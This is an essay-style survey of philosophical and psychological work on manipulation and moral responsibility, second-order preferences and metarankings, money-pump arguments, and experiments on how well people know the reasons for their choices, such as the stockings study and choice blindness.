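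### Whether somebody intended it

Diana has a plan for Ernie, but nobody has one for Bernie. Several philosophers have concluded that another agent's intention makes the difference. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) compares five versions of this idea.

In Gideon Yaffe's fairly realistic version, somebody keeps a child in a dark room for years to make him docile towards a monarch, while another child ends up equally confined and docile through misfortune. Yaffe argues that only the first loses freedom to a manipulator, because the captor would correct any deviation from the plan. The unlucky child could have developed a different character, so more lives were open to him. But Sally would seem no more responsible for George's death if her psychologists all died the moment they finished operating and so could not correct her.

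On Robyn Repko Waller's account, a person deserves less blame or praise for an action whenever another agent intended it and brought it about by intervening, unless the person arranged the intervention. This covers Ernie and Sally, but also a man who eats a Snickers bar because a friend suggested it. Waller can say that the friend's suggestion reduces blame only very slightly, but De Marco and Cyr object that the account doesn't explain why Diana's intervention should reduce it so much more.

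Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias argue that the real source of an action is the earlier event that best predicts it across changes in the circumstances. If a surprising text message would have distracted Ernie, Diana would have foreseen it and made a different zygote. On this view, her decision is the source of his action because it predicts what he does better than his own decision does. De Marco and Cyr reply with a case in which an incompetent surgeon tries to turn a kind woman into a killer and succeeds by pure luck. The surgeon's failures on later patients confirm that the decision predicted almost nothing, but the woman seems no more responsible than Sally.

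A standard objection to all of these theories is that natural forces could do the same thing. Natalie is as sweet as Sally until an electromagnetic storm passes over her house at night and changes her in much the same way. She wakes up, deliberates, and kills her neighbour. If Sally isn't responsible, it is hard to see why Natalie should be. Defenders of manipulator-focused theories often accept that Natalie is responsible, and Xiaofei Liu has argued that such cases support these theories. De Marco disputes Liu's arguments in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*. De Marco and Cyr add a case in which the psychologists go to the wrong address and operate on Sally by mistake. Nobody intended her to kill anyone, but it would be strange if that mistake made her responsible.

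Other people's intentions do affect how we judge, though. In the first of seven experiments, Murray and Lombrozo replicated the finding that people hold someone less responsible if another agent has manipulated that person. The other six tested which features of manipulation cause this. De Marco and Cyr doubt that the results support intention over the size of the change as the explanation. In one version, somebody drugs a businessman so that he desperately wants to kill. In the comparison, a nut falls into his coffee, and he flips the table over to avoid being scalded, killing the person in front of him. Only the drug changes what the man wants, since his reaction to the nut just reveals what he was already like.

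Natalie's case suggests that a desire can be alien to the person who has it even if nobody intended to produce it. An intention may still be needed for the person to have been *wronged*, since a storm can't wrong anyone. But an intention alone doesn't settle whether an influence is objectionable. The Information Philosopher quotes Daniel Dennett, who held in 2003 that manipulation absolves its victims only when the manipulator acts on purpose. He added that educators also influence us for their own purposes, such as making us reliable moral agents, and asked how to tell good education from propaganda and brainwashing.

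### From brainwashing to teasing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls what happens to Sally "global" manipulation, which reprograms all or most of a person's mind, usually by extraordinary means. The entry raises the possibility that ordinary manipulation, such as a guilt trip, does on a small scale what global manipulation does on a large one. It says few people have explored this connection and cites work by Long and by Todd as exceptions.

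The case of Beth is somewhat closer to ordinary life. Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, describes her as a talented student with hobbies and friends. Her professor can't persuade her to spend all her time studying, so the professor has neuroscientists secretly make her care more about school and less about everything else. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons on both sides and stays to study. Because nobody dies, it is easier to ask whether the choice was Beth's without also asking whom to punish. But the change is still sudden and secret, and it happens without any effort on her part.

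The friend who teases the writer about ambition has no such method. Teasing might change how the writer feels about ambition, but it would probably leave in place their promise to the editor and their admiration for certain novelists. These give the writer a standpoint, in Watson's sense, from which to disown the new attitude. Sally has no such standpoint because the psychologists erased the values that would have provided one. Complete replacement must be rare outside fiction, but an influencer with one thing to sell would only need to remove the endorsement that stood in the way, which is closer to what happened to Robert.

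Gradual change makes the historical tests harder to apply. A writer who hears the same joke for six months has many chances to assess it, and sometimes argues back or sees the point. The teasing bypasses their capacities on some days and engages them on others. If we ask Christman's question in January, the writer would resist becoming someone who despises ambition, but by June they may not mind. Each step was small enough for the writer to accept at the time, so it matters a great deal whether we apply the test to each step or to the whole change.

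The influence is also slow in Pereboom's third case, in which a whole society makes Plum egoistic. If this excuses Plum, slow influence can matter as much as surgery. But most people's upbringing also gave them values before they could assess any, so a historical theory strict enough to condemn six months of teasing may also condemn most childhoods.

Reactions to a real case are less clear-cut. In a 1987 essay, Watson discussed Robert Alton Harris, who callously murdered two boys and whose life had consisted almost entirely of abuse, youth detention and prison. Readers who learn of this history tend to become ambivalent about blaming Harris, though they don't stop blaming him altogether. Watson didn't argue that the history made him incapable of responsible action. No one had planned for Harris to turn out as he did, so readers' ambivalence can't be a response to a manipulator's intention.

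Even influence that clearly bypasses a person's capacities can be too slight to excuse what they do. Mele imagines Carl, who has committed himself to six months without snacks. About once a day, a manipulator flashes subliminal messages that give him an urge he could resist, and he gives in about one time in twenty. Carl also gets similar urges on his own, and Mele finds it implausible that his responsibility for eating the snack depends on which sort of urge it was. The manipulator hasn't changed what Carl endorses, so Carl can still regret the snack and try to avoid the next one. He may be fully responsible for eating it, and that needn't make the manipulator less blameworthy. De Marco and Cyr cite arguments by Kaiserman and Sartorio that responsibility is not a fixed quantity that one person loses as another gains it.

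## Rational choice theory: ranking one's own preferences, and losing by their instability

Decision theorists usually describe a person by a single ranking of options. Once Carl has eaten a snack, his vow to give them up has no obvious place in that description. The problem is worse on the view, common among economists, that a preference is just a pattern of choice. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) explain that on this view someone strictly prefers one thing to another only if they never choose the second when both are available. Since Carl sometimes gives in, he would have no strict preference between eating snacks and abstaining. Strohmaier and Messerli instead treat preferences as mental states that help cause choices. Models of second-order preference need something like this, because they are about people who choose one thing and wish they preferred another.

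### A smoker who would prefer to prefer abstaining

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the first formal illustration in 1974, three years after Frankfurt's essay. His example, as Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, summarises it, is a heavy smoker with these two preferences:

smoke ≻ abstain

(abstain ≻ smoke) ≻ (smoke ≻ abstain)

A smoker can prefer smoking to abstaining and still, without contradiction, prefer to have the opposite preference. Whether a theory can express this second preference depends on what it lets people rank. Economists commonly rank bundles of goods, which don't include preferences. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rank propositions instead. "I prefer abstaining" is a proposition just as "I smoke" is, so a person can rank it against others.

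Some philosophers doubt that a rational person could fit Jeffrey's description. If the smoker puts smoking first, the preference for smoking gets them what they want most, while the opposite preference would lead them to abstain. The preference they already have is therefore the better one to have, if preferences are judged by the choices they lead to.

I think the smoker has a good answer, which is that a preference also affects what a choice is like. Abstaining with a craving may be worse than smoking, while abstaining without one is better. Suppose the smoker values the four combinations like this, with invented numbers:

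| What the smoker does | What the smoker prefers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | Abstaining | 10 |
| Smokes | Smoking | 6 |
| Abstains | Smoking | 3 |
| Smokes | Abstaining | 0 |

While the smoker prefers smoking, smoking has a utility of 6 and abstaining has a utility of 3. Abstaining without that preference would have a utility of 10. If a course of treatment would reliably change the preference but reduce utility by 3, the smoker should take it, because 10 − 3 is more than 6. If it would reduce utility by 5, the smoker should keep smoking, but can still sincerely wish to prefer abstaining.

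Donald Bruckner reached a similar conclusion in 2011. He rejected the view that second-order preferences override first-order ones, which would mean that the smoker ought to abstain simply because they would prefer to prefer abstaining. He also rejected the weaker view that a second-order preference adds force to whichever first-order preference the person would like to have. For Bruckner, a second-order preference is irrelevant to actions aimed at ordinary ends, such as enjoying a cigarette after dinner. It matters only for actions that change or maintain a first-order preference, such as taking the course of treatment, or smoking the cigarette to the extent that it keeps the habit going. He concluded that second-order preferences belong in the same ordering as everything else a person cares about, as they do in the table.

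Second-order preferences can be foolish, which helps Bruckner's case. He cites an example from A. C. W. Bethel in which someone wants a Porsche, wants not to want one, and decides to get rid of the second want because it is spoiling their fun. If second-order preferences always took priority, this person would be making a mistake. But Bruckner's view also means that second-order preferences give limited protection against other people. If the smoker's wish to change is one consideration among many, a tobacco company can outweigh it by making smoking pleasant enough or treatment inconvenient enough, without having to remove it.

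### Ranking the rankings

Jeffrey's smoker has two options, so there are only two strict orders to compare. In the 1970s, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed something more general. He thought economists were asking too much of a single ranking. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces a 1977 passage in which he says economists use one ranking to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarize what they think they should do, and describe what they actually choose. Sen wrote that somebody with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

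Once a person has several rankings, we can ask how they would rank those. Sen called the result a metaranking. Give the writer a third option, a nap, and there are six strict orderings:

1. writing, sun, nap
2. writing, nap, sun
3. sun, writing, nap
4. sun, nap, writing
5. nap, writing, sun
6. nap, sun, writing

A metaranking puts these six in order. The writer might most like to have the first, settle for the second, and be ashamed of the last two.

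Sen was mainly interested in morality, where a metaranking can identify the best ordering and also show which of two imperfect orderings is less bad. He applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if neither does. If each acted as though they most wanted neither of them to confess, both would do better, even by their actual rankings. So someone can have a reason to favour an ordering other than their own without feeling any temptation or regret.

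Three options have six strict orderings, and those six can themselves be ranked in 720 ways. Four options have 24 orderings, and five have 120. Few people can hold a complete metaranking in their heads, and Sen allowed metarankings to be partial. Economists have since looked for ways to infer the rest of a metaranking from simpler information. *Measuring Differences of Opinion* (Nana Noumi, Pongou and Tchantcho, 2025) develops a formal framework for inferring how individuals might rank preference orderings.

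A simple way to rank preference orderings is to count how many pairs each one reverses from the ordering the person would most like to have. This leaves ties. Putting the nap above the sun reverses one pair, and so does putting the sun above writing, but the writer probably minds the second more. Ji breaks such ties by scoring the options themselves. He assumes that the writer will face one of the three possible pairs, each equally likely, and will choose by the ordering being evaluated. The ordering's value is the sum of the scores of the options chosen across the three pairs. If the writer's ideal scores are 10 for writing, 4 for sun and 0 for a nap, the ideal ordering is worth 24, the one that puts the nap above the sun 20, and the one that puts the sun above writing 18.

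| Ordering | Pairs reversed | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, sun, nap | 0 | 24 |
| Writing, nap, sun | 1 | 20 |
| Sun, writing, nap | 1 | 18 |
| Nap, writing, sun | 2 | 10 |
| Sun, nap, writing | 2 | 8 |
| Nap, sun, writing | 3 | 4 |

On this approach, three scores determine the entire metaranking. That makes it much more believable that people have metarankings, but it also means that anyone who changed the writer's ideal score for sunshine could rearrange several rows at once.

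The method leaves out people who would rather have no preference at all. Ji describes a mother with a spare ticket to Paris who has always had a favourite child and thinks a parent should ideally be indifferent. To include her, Ji has to drop one of the model's assumptions.

### Coffee, beer and what else was on the menu

Ji's main concern is that what a choice reveals about someone depends on what they turned down. One business owner took $10 when the alternative was nothing, and another took $20 when the alternative was $30. An investor looking for a partner who cares about money should prefer the first, although the second made more.

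Ji therefore defines preferring a preference as preferring to *behave* as if one had it. This is narrower than wanting to be in a certain state of mind. A killer who has decided not to kill may still want to be rid of the desire, and Ji's definition doesn't cover that further wish. The value of choosing option x from a menu A is

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

where v scores options by the ranking the person thinks they should ideally have, and r(A) is a reference option from the same menu. When there is only one option, it is its own reference and the value is 0, because a person who had no alternative has shown nothing about their preferences.

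Suppose someone with a drinking problem thinks they should prefer coffee to beer, so that v(coffee) = 1 and v(beer) = 0. If the reference is the best option on the menu, choosing coffee is worth 1 − 1 = 0 and choosing beer is worth 0 − 1 = −1. This person can feel guilt but never pride, and would be at least as happy with no beer in the house. Ji calls this attitude pure paternalism. If the reference is the worst option, choosing coffee is worth 1 − 0 = 1 and choosing beer is worth 0 − 0 = 0. The person can then be proud of choosing coffee and loses nothing by having the choice, an attitude Ji calls pure libertarianism.

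Neither attitude is quite believable, since most people feel guilty about some choices and proud of others. In a more realistic version, the reference depends on how tempted the person expects to be. Let t ≥ 0 be the pull of the beer, and let coffee have no pull. The reference is the highest sum of an option's ideal score and its pull, minus the highest pull on the menu, which here gives max(1, t) − t. If t is 0, the reference is worth 1 and there is no pride in choosing coffee, just as people take no pride in choosing clean water over polluted water. If t is 0.4, the reference is worth 0.6, so choosing coffee is worth 0.4 and choosing beer −0.6. If t is 1 or more, the reference is worth 0, so choosing coffee is worth 1 and choosing beer 0.

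By this measure, an advertiser who makes beer more tempting also makes refusing it more admirable and giving in less shameful, so a drinker under enough pressure has nothing to reproach themselves with. People sometimes excuse themselves this way, and it may be fair, but the basic model ignores the fact that they still drank the beer, because it leaves out what happens after the choice. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji, 2026) includes both what a person gets and what their choice reveals, which allows for a trade-off between the best outcome and the best choice.

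In all these versions, coffee scores 1 more than beer. The reference matters only when the menu changes, so if the menu never changed, the drinker would behave like someone with an ordinary first-order preference for coffee. This makes second-order preferences hard to observe. Ji suggests a test in which a person who cares only about money picks someone to divide a sum between the two of them, after seeing how each candidate divided money in the past. The person is in effect choosing among other people's preferences, but it isn't clear that we judge our own in the same way.

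### How a small push can reverse a ranking

Resisting temptation doesn't always involve a second-order preference. Ji mentions Mele's argument that someone may turn down a piece of cake as a compromise between two first-order desires, without any view about which desires to have. A ranking can also change at the level of first-order desires, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose the writer cares about achievement and pleasure. An hour of writing scores 8 for achievement and 3 for pleasure, and a walk scores 2 and 8. Let w be the weight the writer gives to achievement, between 0 and 1, with the rest going to pleasure. The totals are

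Writing: 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w

Walking: 2w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 6w

The two scores are equal when 11w = 5, or w ≈ 0.45. Writing scores 5.5 to walking's 5 at w = 0.5, but walking scores 5.6 to writing's 5 at w = 0.4. The friend who keeps talking about the warm grass therefore only has to move the weight from 0.5 to 0.4 to change the choice. The writer has learned nothing new, has the same two options, and still thinks that writing is the greater achievement and walking the greater pleasure.

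A more ambitious writer, with w = 0.9, favours writing by 7.5 to 2.6. To reverse that ranking, the friend would have to halve the weight on achievement, a change almost ten times as large as the smallest one that works on the writer with w = 0.5. But both writers choose to write on an ordinary afternoon, so someone who watched only their choices couldn't tell which of them was easy to influence.

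This suggests a more careful version of Zard's claim that people's priorities are "always fluid": the weights might change constantly while the ranking stays the same. For example, a writer whose weight on achievement drifts between 0.6 and 0.95 never prefers the walk. To exploit the drift, an influencer needs either people who value two options almost equally or a way to change the weight substantially. Finding out how far real people's priorities move would take experiments.

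The friend could get the same result by changing a score. If a glowing description convinces the writer that the walk would score 10 for pleasure, walking wins by 6 to 5.5 even at w = 0.5. That is a change in belief, like the one a false forecast would cause. A shift in the weight looks more like what Strohmaier and Messerli call a fundamental change, one that doesn't come from learning about the world. But a defender of stable preferences could say that the friend's talk reminded the writer how pleasant grass is, and so changed a score. In a real conversation, it would often be hard to tell whether the score or the weight had changed.

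The writer can also have a second-order preference about the weight. A writer whose weight is 0.4 might wish it were 0.7, and changing the actual weight needn't change the weight the writer wishes for.

### Filling a gap

It may be more realistic to assume that the writer has only ruled out some weights, rather than settled on an exact one as assumed so far. Suppose they are sure that achievement deserves a weight between 0.3 and 0.7, but have not narrowed it further. Walking wins by 6.2 to 4.5 at 0.3, and writing wins by 6.5 to 3.8 at 0.7, so the writer has no ranking of the two. If they were instead sure that the weight lies between 0.6 and 0.9, they would rank writing first, because it wins at every weight in that range.

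The friend can influence the undecided writer without contradicting anything the writer already thought. Persuading the writer that achievement deserves no more than 0.4 is enough to put walking ahead. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that where rankings are incomplete, preference change includes gaining and losing preferences as well as reversing them. The writer may not notice that gaining a preference is a change, since it could feel like making up one's mind.

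The walk isn't a mistake by the writer's own standards either. *Reason and Justice* distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option beats. When the writer can't rank writing and walking, both are maximal and neither is optimal. Insisting on an optimal option would leave the writer stuck, but accepting a maximal one allows either choice. Someone who sways that choice can therefore determine how the writer spends the afternoon without making the writer do anything unreasonable.

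Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, model this with two rankings. One contains only the comparisons that a person finds obvious or easy, so it can have gaps. The other records what the person chooses from every pair, and it needn't be fully consistent. The choices must agree with the easy comparisons. If the person easily ranks A above B and chooses B over C, they must also choose A over C, and the same holds if they choose A over B and easily rank B above C.

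That second requirement limits what an influencer can do. Suppose the writer easily prefers a quiet room to a noisy one but has no ranking of the garden against either. If the friend gets the writer to prefer the garden to the quiet room, the writer must then prefer the garden to the noisy room too. A writer who forgets this can give up the quiet room for the garden, then let someone else talk them into giving up the garden for the noisy room an hour later. Neither trade goes against a preference they started with, but they end up in the noisy room, which they rank below the quiet room they gave up.

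### Ten swaps

The usual way to show that unstable preferences are costly is to imagine someone trading on them. Suppose a person has a ticket to a concert, and a friend has one to a play on the same evening. The person prefers the play one day and the concert the next, and each day pays 1 to swap for the ticket they prefer. After ten swaps they have the concert ticket they began with and are 10 poorer.

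The person gets nothing for the 10 they pay to swap tickets, because a ticket is no use until the evening. If they were paying to move between two desks instead, and sat each day at the one they liked better that day, the same 10 would buy them ten days at the desk they preferred, which would be expensive but still of some benefit.

The standard reply is that someone who foresees the changes can refuse to trade. Suppose they know there will be ten offers and which ticket they will prefer each time. At the tenth they will prefer the concert, so they will end up with the concert ticket whichever ticket they have by then. At the ninth they will prefer the play, but if they bought the play ticket they would pay 1 for it and another 1 to swap back at the tenth, so they should refuse. The same reasoning applies to the seventh, fifth, third and first offers. They keep the concert ticket throughout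 and lose nothing, although their ranking changes as often as before.

Refusing takes no willpower here, because the person knows that swapping can't get them to the play. People who foresee how their ranking will change are therefore much harder to exploit with a money pump, which gives Zard's remark about consciousness a more definite role.

A person often needs much less than perfect foresight. Suppose someone with the concert ticket values the play at 3 more today, but thinks there is a one in four chance that they will change their mind. If they pay 1 to swap now, they have a three in four chance of a net gain of 2, and a one in four chance of paying another 1 to swap back, for a net loss of 2. Judged by today's ranking, they gain 1 on average. If they wait and swap only if they still want to, they have a three in four chance of gaining 2 and otherwise lose nothing, so they gain 1.5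 on average. Knowing that they might change their mind is enough to make waiting the better choice, but a seller who says that the offer ends today takes that choice away.

Foresight helps less against a single sale. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes someone who plans to watch one episode of a television show during a coffee break, but then prefers to watch another. Unlike the ticket holder, this person can have what they now want. They may still prefer the second episode even if they foresaw the change. They could unplug the television beforehand, but that is a burden too. The paper notes that such people seem to do better by their own lights if they resist without burdensome precautions, which makes it puzzling whether giving in is irrational. An influencer who can shift someone's ranking for ten minutes doesn't need ten swaps if they can sell that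 person something non-returnable in that time.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

The ten swaps resemble a better-known argument called the money pump, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A. She pays a dealer 10 cents to swap A for C, another 10 cents to swap C for B, and another 10 cents to swap B for A. She now has her original stamp back and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the swaps.

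The collector loses money because of three preferences that she holds the whole time. Whichever stamp she has, there is another she would rather have, so she can't use her preferences to decide which to keep. The ticket holder can always decide, because on any given day one ticket is at the top of an orderly ranking, but the top ticket changes over time. This difference matters for whether we should call them irrational.

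Even the collector's loss depends on assuming that she can trade stamps for money and that the next swap is always worth some further sum to her, however much she has already paid. A collector who noticed the dollars adding up might stop.

Cycles of preference can have an innocent origin. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, box 2 has a nicer green ball than box 3, and box 3 has a nicer blue ball than box 1. In each comparison the other two colours seem equally attractive. Someone who judges each pair by the one difference they notice will prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. The writer with a weight of 0.5 gives each option a single total, and totals can't form a cycle, so this could happen to them only if their weight depended on which pair they were looking at.

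An influencer can also cause a cycle by changing only one preference. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine Lane, who prefers David Bowie to Britney Spears and Britney Spears to the Bee Gees. If somebody gets Lane to prefer the Bee Gees to Bowie, Lane has to change at least one other preference or end up like the stamp collector. A person who cares about consistency may therefore revise other preferences to fit the new one, even though nobody had tried to change them.

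People can also go wrong in small steps, without a cycle of three or a change of mind. In a case by the philosopher Warren Quinn, someone wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week they may turn it up by one in exchange for $10,000, but they can never turn it down. The extra pain from one step is negligible, so every week the money seems worth it. Eventually they may be in such pain that they would gladly give up the whole fortune to be back at 0. Foresight alone doesn't solve this. The wearer can see where the steps lead, but next week's step still looks worth taking, and nothing marks the right place to stop.

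The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou answers that disorderly preferences can be rationally permissible, but that rational people won't always act on them (discussed in Thoma 2024, *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*). At some point the wearer has to refuse a step they would prefer to take. This seems the right advice for the writer too, whose friend's jokes about ambition were each harmless enough to accept.

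### Changing one's mind

None of these arguments shows that changing one's mind is irrational. The basic rules about preferences apply to what someone prefers at one time. They forbid preferring the concert to the play and the play to the concert at once, but they allow someone who preferred the concert on Monday to prefer the play on Tuesday. Strohmaier and Messerli mention a child who wanted to be a firefighter and grew up to prefer tax accountancy, a change that may be a little sad but involves no error.

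Such a change isn't profitable in the way the ten swaps are, either, because the accountant's ranking changed once and stayed changed, so nobody could have charged for more than one swap. To lose repeatedly, a person has to keep changing back. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* draws a related distinction between someone who alternates between several preferences, perhaps because of different roles or goals, and someone whose single preference evolves with experience. Either person may or may not identify with the change. Both could be called "fluid", but only the one who alternates could lose money through the ten swaps.

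People may have fewer settled preferences than the arguments assume. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that the traditional view, on which all of a person's beliefs and desires should cohere, faces serious challenges from evidence that people often construct preferences when asked for them. If the ticket holder formed one preference on Monday and another on Tuesday, the second doesn't violate a settled ranking, because there wasn't one. But they are still 10 poorer, which gives them a reason to keep track of how their preferences change, even if no single preference was a mistake.

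Coherence is also a poor test of whether somebody has interfered. If the friend lowers the weight on achievement to 0.1 and it stays there, the writer's new ranking is complete, free of cycles and safe from every pump in this section. But a writer who still wished to put work first would have lost something that counting swaps would not measure. The economist David George argues against markets on the ground that they can cause this kind of loss, leaving people with preferences they would prefer not to have.

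Foresight doesn't settle which preference to keep. The ticket holder who refuses every swap ends up at the concert only because they happened to prefer it at the tenth offer. With an eleventh, they would have gone to the play. So whoever controls the last change in preference, or decides when the offers stop, controls where the ticket holder spends the evening. The ticket holder could instead ask which ticket they would prefer to prefer, and give the other one away. That works only if their second-order preference is steadier than the ranking it is supposed to settle, and if the friend with the other ticket hasn't already influenced it.

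## Experiments on how well people know their own priorities

The ticket holder could avoid the ten swaps only by knowing their own mind well enough to predict it. Zard doubts that people usually know themselves this well, and calls the ordering of their desires "rarely fully conscious", a phrase that could mean at least three things.

The writer might be restless all afternoon without realising that they want to go outside. Or they might know that they want both to write and to sit in the sun, but be wrong about how much weight they give to achievement relative to pleasure. Or they might know all of this but be wrong about where the desire for sun came from, thinking they noticed the weather themselves when the friend has been talking about it since lunch.

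Each kind of ignorance makes the writer easier to influence. If the writer doesn't realise they want to go outside, they won't be on guard against an excuse to do so. If they overestimate how much achievement matters to them, they won't expect a small push to change their plans. And if they don't know that the friend produced the desire, they have no reason to discount it.

Nobody could list everything that went into a choice, so the word "fully" makes Zard's claim easy to satisfy. It is more useful to ask how much people know, and about what.

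### Identical stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. In one of their studies, interviewers pretending to run a consumer survey asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it had mattered, virtually everyone said no.

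The shoppers could say which pair they preferred, but not why. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. They think it more likely that people explain their choices as an outsider would, by guessing at plausible causes, such as the sheerness of the stockings rather than their place on the table.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea by having women read a long file on someone applying for a job at a crisis centre. The file varied in details such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant and said how each fact had affected their ratings. The researchers could work out the actual effect of each fact by comparing the ratings of participants who had read it with the ratings of those who hadn't.

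The correlation between reported and actual effects was 0.94 for ratings of intelligence, 0.14 for sympathy, 0.11 for flexibility, and −0.31 for how much participants liked the applicant, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Outsiders who had seen only a brief summary of each fact gave similar answers and were about as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a correct report isn't evidence of introspection unless it is more accurate than an outsider's.

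These correlations are less reliable than they look, because each rests on only five facts. They also use group averages, so some participants may have known quite well what had swayed them. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that participants did have access to their own mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson also say that they mostly picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, which makes their studies a poor guide to how often people are wrong. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson admitted in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

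Even in 1977, Nisbett and Wilson didn't say that people are generally ignorant of what they want. They accepted that people know more about their own emotions, evaluations and plans than observers do, and thought that people mistake this for knowledge of how those states arose. (The philosopher Eric Cave draws a different line, between conscious concerns and other motives, in arguing about which influences are wrong.)

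Some of the older experiments they reviewed do raise doubts about whether people know their current attitudes. Valins and Ray had people who feared snakes listen to what they were told was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock but stayed steady for slides of snakes. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who knew that the sounds meant nothing, but they didn't report being less afraid. Their fear may have faded without their noticing, or they may have been just as afraid but a little braver.

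In an experiment by Bem and McConnell, participants wrote essays against their own opinions, and those who felt they had chosen to do so moved towards the position they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as the old one, while a control group remembered correctly. If preferences work the same way, people may find it hard to notice that their rankings keep changing, because each new ranking feels like the one they always had.

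### Defending a choice one did not make

Averages for a group can't show that any particular person's explanation is false. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to show that individual people's explanations were false. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research, which they say had been widely cited but followed up very little.

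An experimenter showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three trials, the experimenter used a second card, hidden behind the first, to hand over the face the participant had just turned down.

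Participants noticed 46 of 354 switches (13%) as they happened. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes everyone who said afterwards that they had noticed something. People who could take as long as they liked noticed a somewhat larger share than those who had two or five seconds. But even with unlimited time and faces that looked quite different from each other, they noticed no more than 27% of the switches as they happened.

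Most participants then explained why they preferred a face they hadn't picked. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones for genuine choices. Some participants gave reasons that can't have guided their choice, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde. Others mentioned something true only of the face they had originally picked, such as a smile when the woman in front of them looked solemn, so some trace of the real reasons occasionally survived.

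Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants saw the switch but were too polite or embarrassed to say so. Researchers call this failure to notice the switch choice blindness. In a later study, the same group switched samples of jam and tea after people had chosen between them, and participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall. Even with tastes as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half. *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which applies the method to investments and pensions, summarises the earlier research as showing that many people miss the switch even after allowing for attention, engagement with the task and social pressure.

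Two faces may look very different and still be about equally attractive, so a participant who barely preferred one had little reason to keep track of which they had picked. Missing the switch therefore doesn't show that they didn't know what they wanted. The writer would presumably notice if they asked for a finished draft and got a bus ticket to the beach. The participants' explanations are stronger evidence than the missed switches, because they show that a fluent, sincere and specific reason for a preference can be false, and that the person giving it may not be able to tell.

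Explaining a switched choice can also affect what people prefer afterwards. In a 2014 study, Johansson, Hall and colleagues had participants choose between the same faces a second time. Participants were more likely to choose a face they had first rejected if the experimenter had passed it off as their choice. The writer's friend could try something similar by saying "you told me this morning you'd rather be outside" and asking why. If the writer doesn't remember otherwise and comes up with a reason, that reason may help create the preference. Choosing between faces is very different from choosing life plans, though, and the writer would probably remember caring about the draft.

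### Reporting one's own weights

Researchers need many choices from each person to find out whether people know how much weight they give to each consideration. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, recruited 300 Americans for each of three studies and had every participant make 100 choices. In two studies, people chose between imaginary homes to rent. In the third, they chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer for one of them. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby.

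The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much every attribute had counted, on a scale from −1 to 1. Each estimate is a weight, like the one the writer gives to achievement. The researchers also estimated whether the person had used any of three shortcuts: deciding on the basis of a single attribute, treating all the attributes they cared about as equally important, or noting which home was bigger without considering by how much. Participants then reported the weights and shortcuts they thought they had used.

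| Choices | Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | The same, without people who used a single attribute | Share who reported all their shortcuts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Homes, new pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

Around half of the people choosing homes relied on one attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation by naming it. But leaving these people out lowers the averages only slightly. Reports about shortcuts were much less accurate, though better than the 17% that guessing would produce.

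Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard by comparing the participants with outsiders. Each outsider saw all of one participant's choices, guessed that person's weights and shortcuts, and earned a bonus for accuracy. The participants did better even without a bonus. On average, their correlations were 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. Participants with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which suggests that memories of earlier choices don't explain the advantage. Morris and colleagues think direct introspection is the most likely explanation, but they don't claim to have proved it.

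These results surprised specialists. The researchers described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation for the weights. Their mean prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted a figure as high as 0.80. Senior faculty were further off than graduate students. Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism seems to have lasted longer in the field than the evidence warranted.

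The participants had some help. The researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, though not that they would have to report it, and the table named every attribute that could matter. A table like that would not have included the position of a pair of stockings. This may largely explain why the two sets of experiments seem to disagree. People can be good at reporting how they weighed the factors they considered and still miss an influence they never thought of as a factor.

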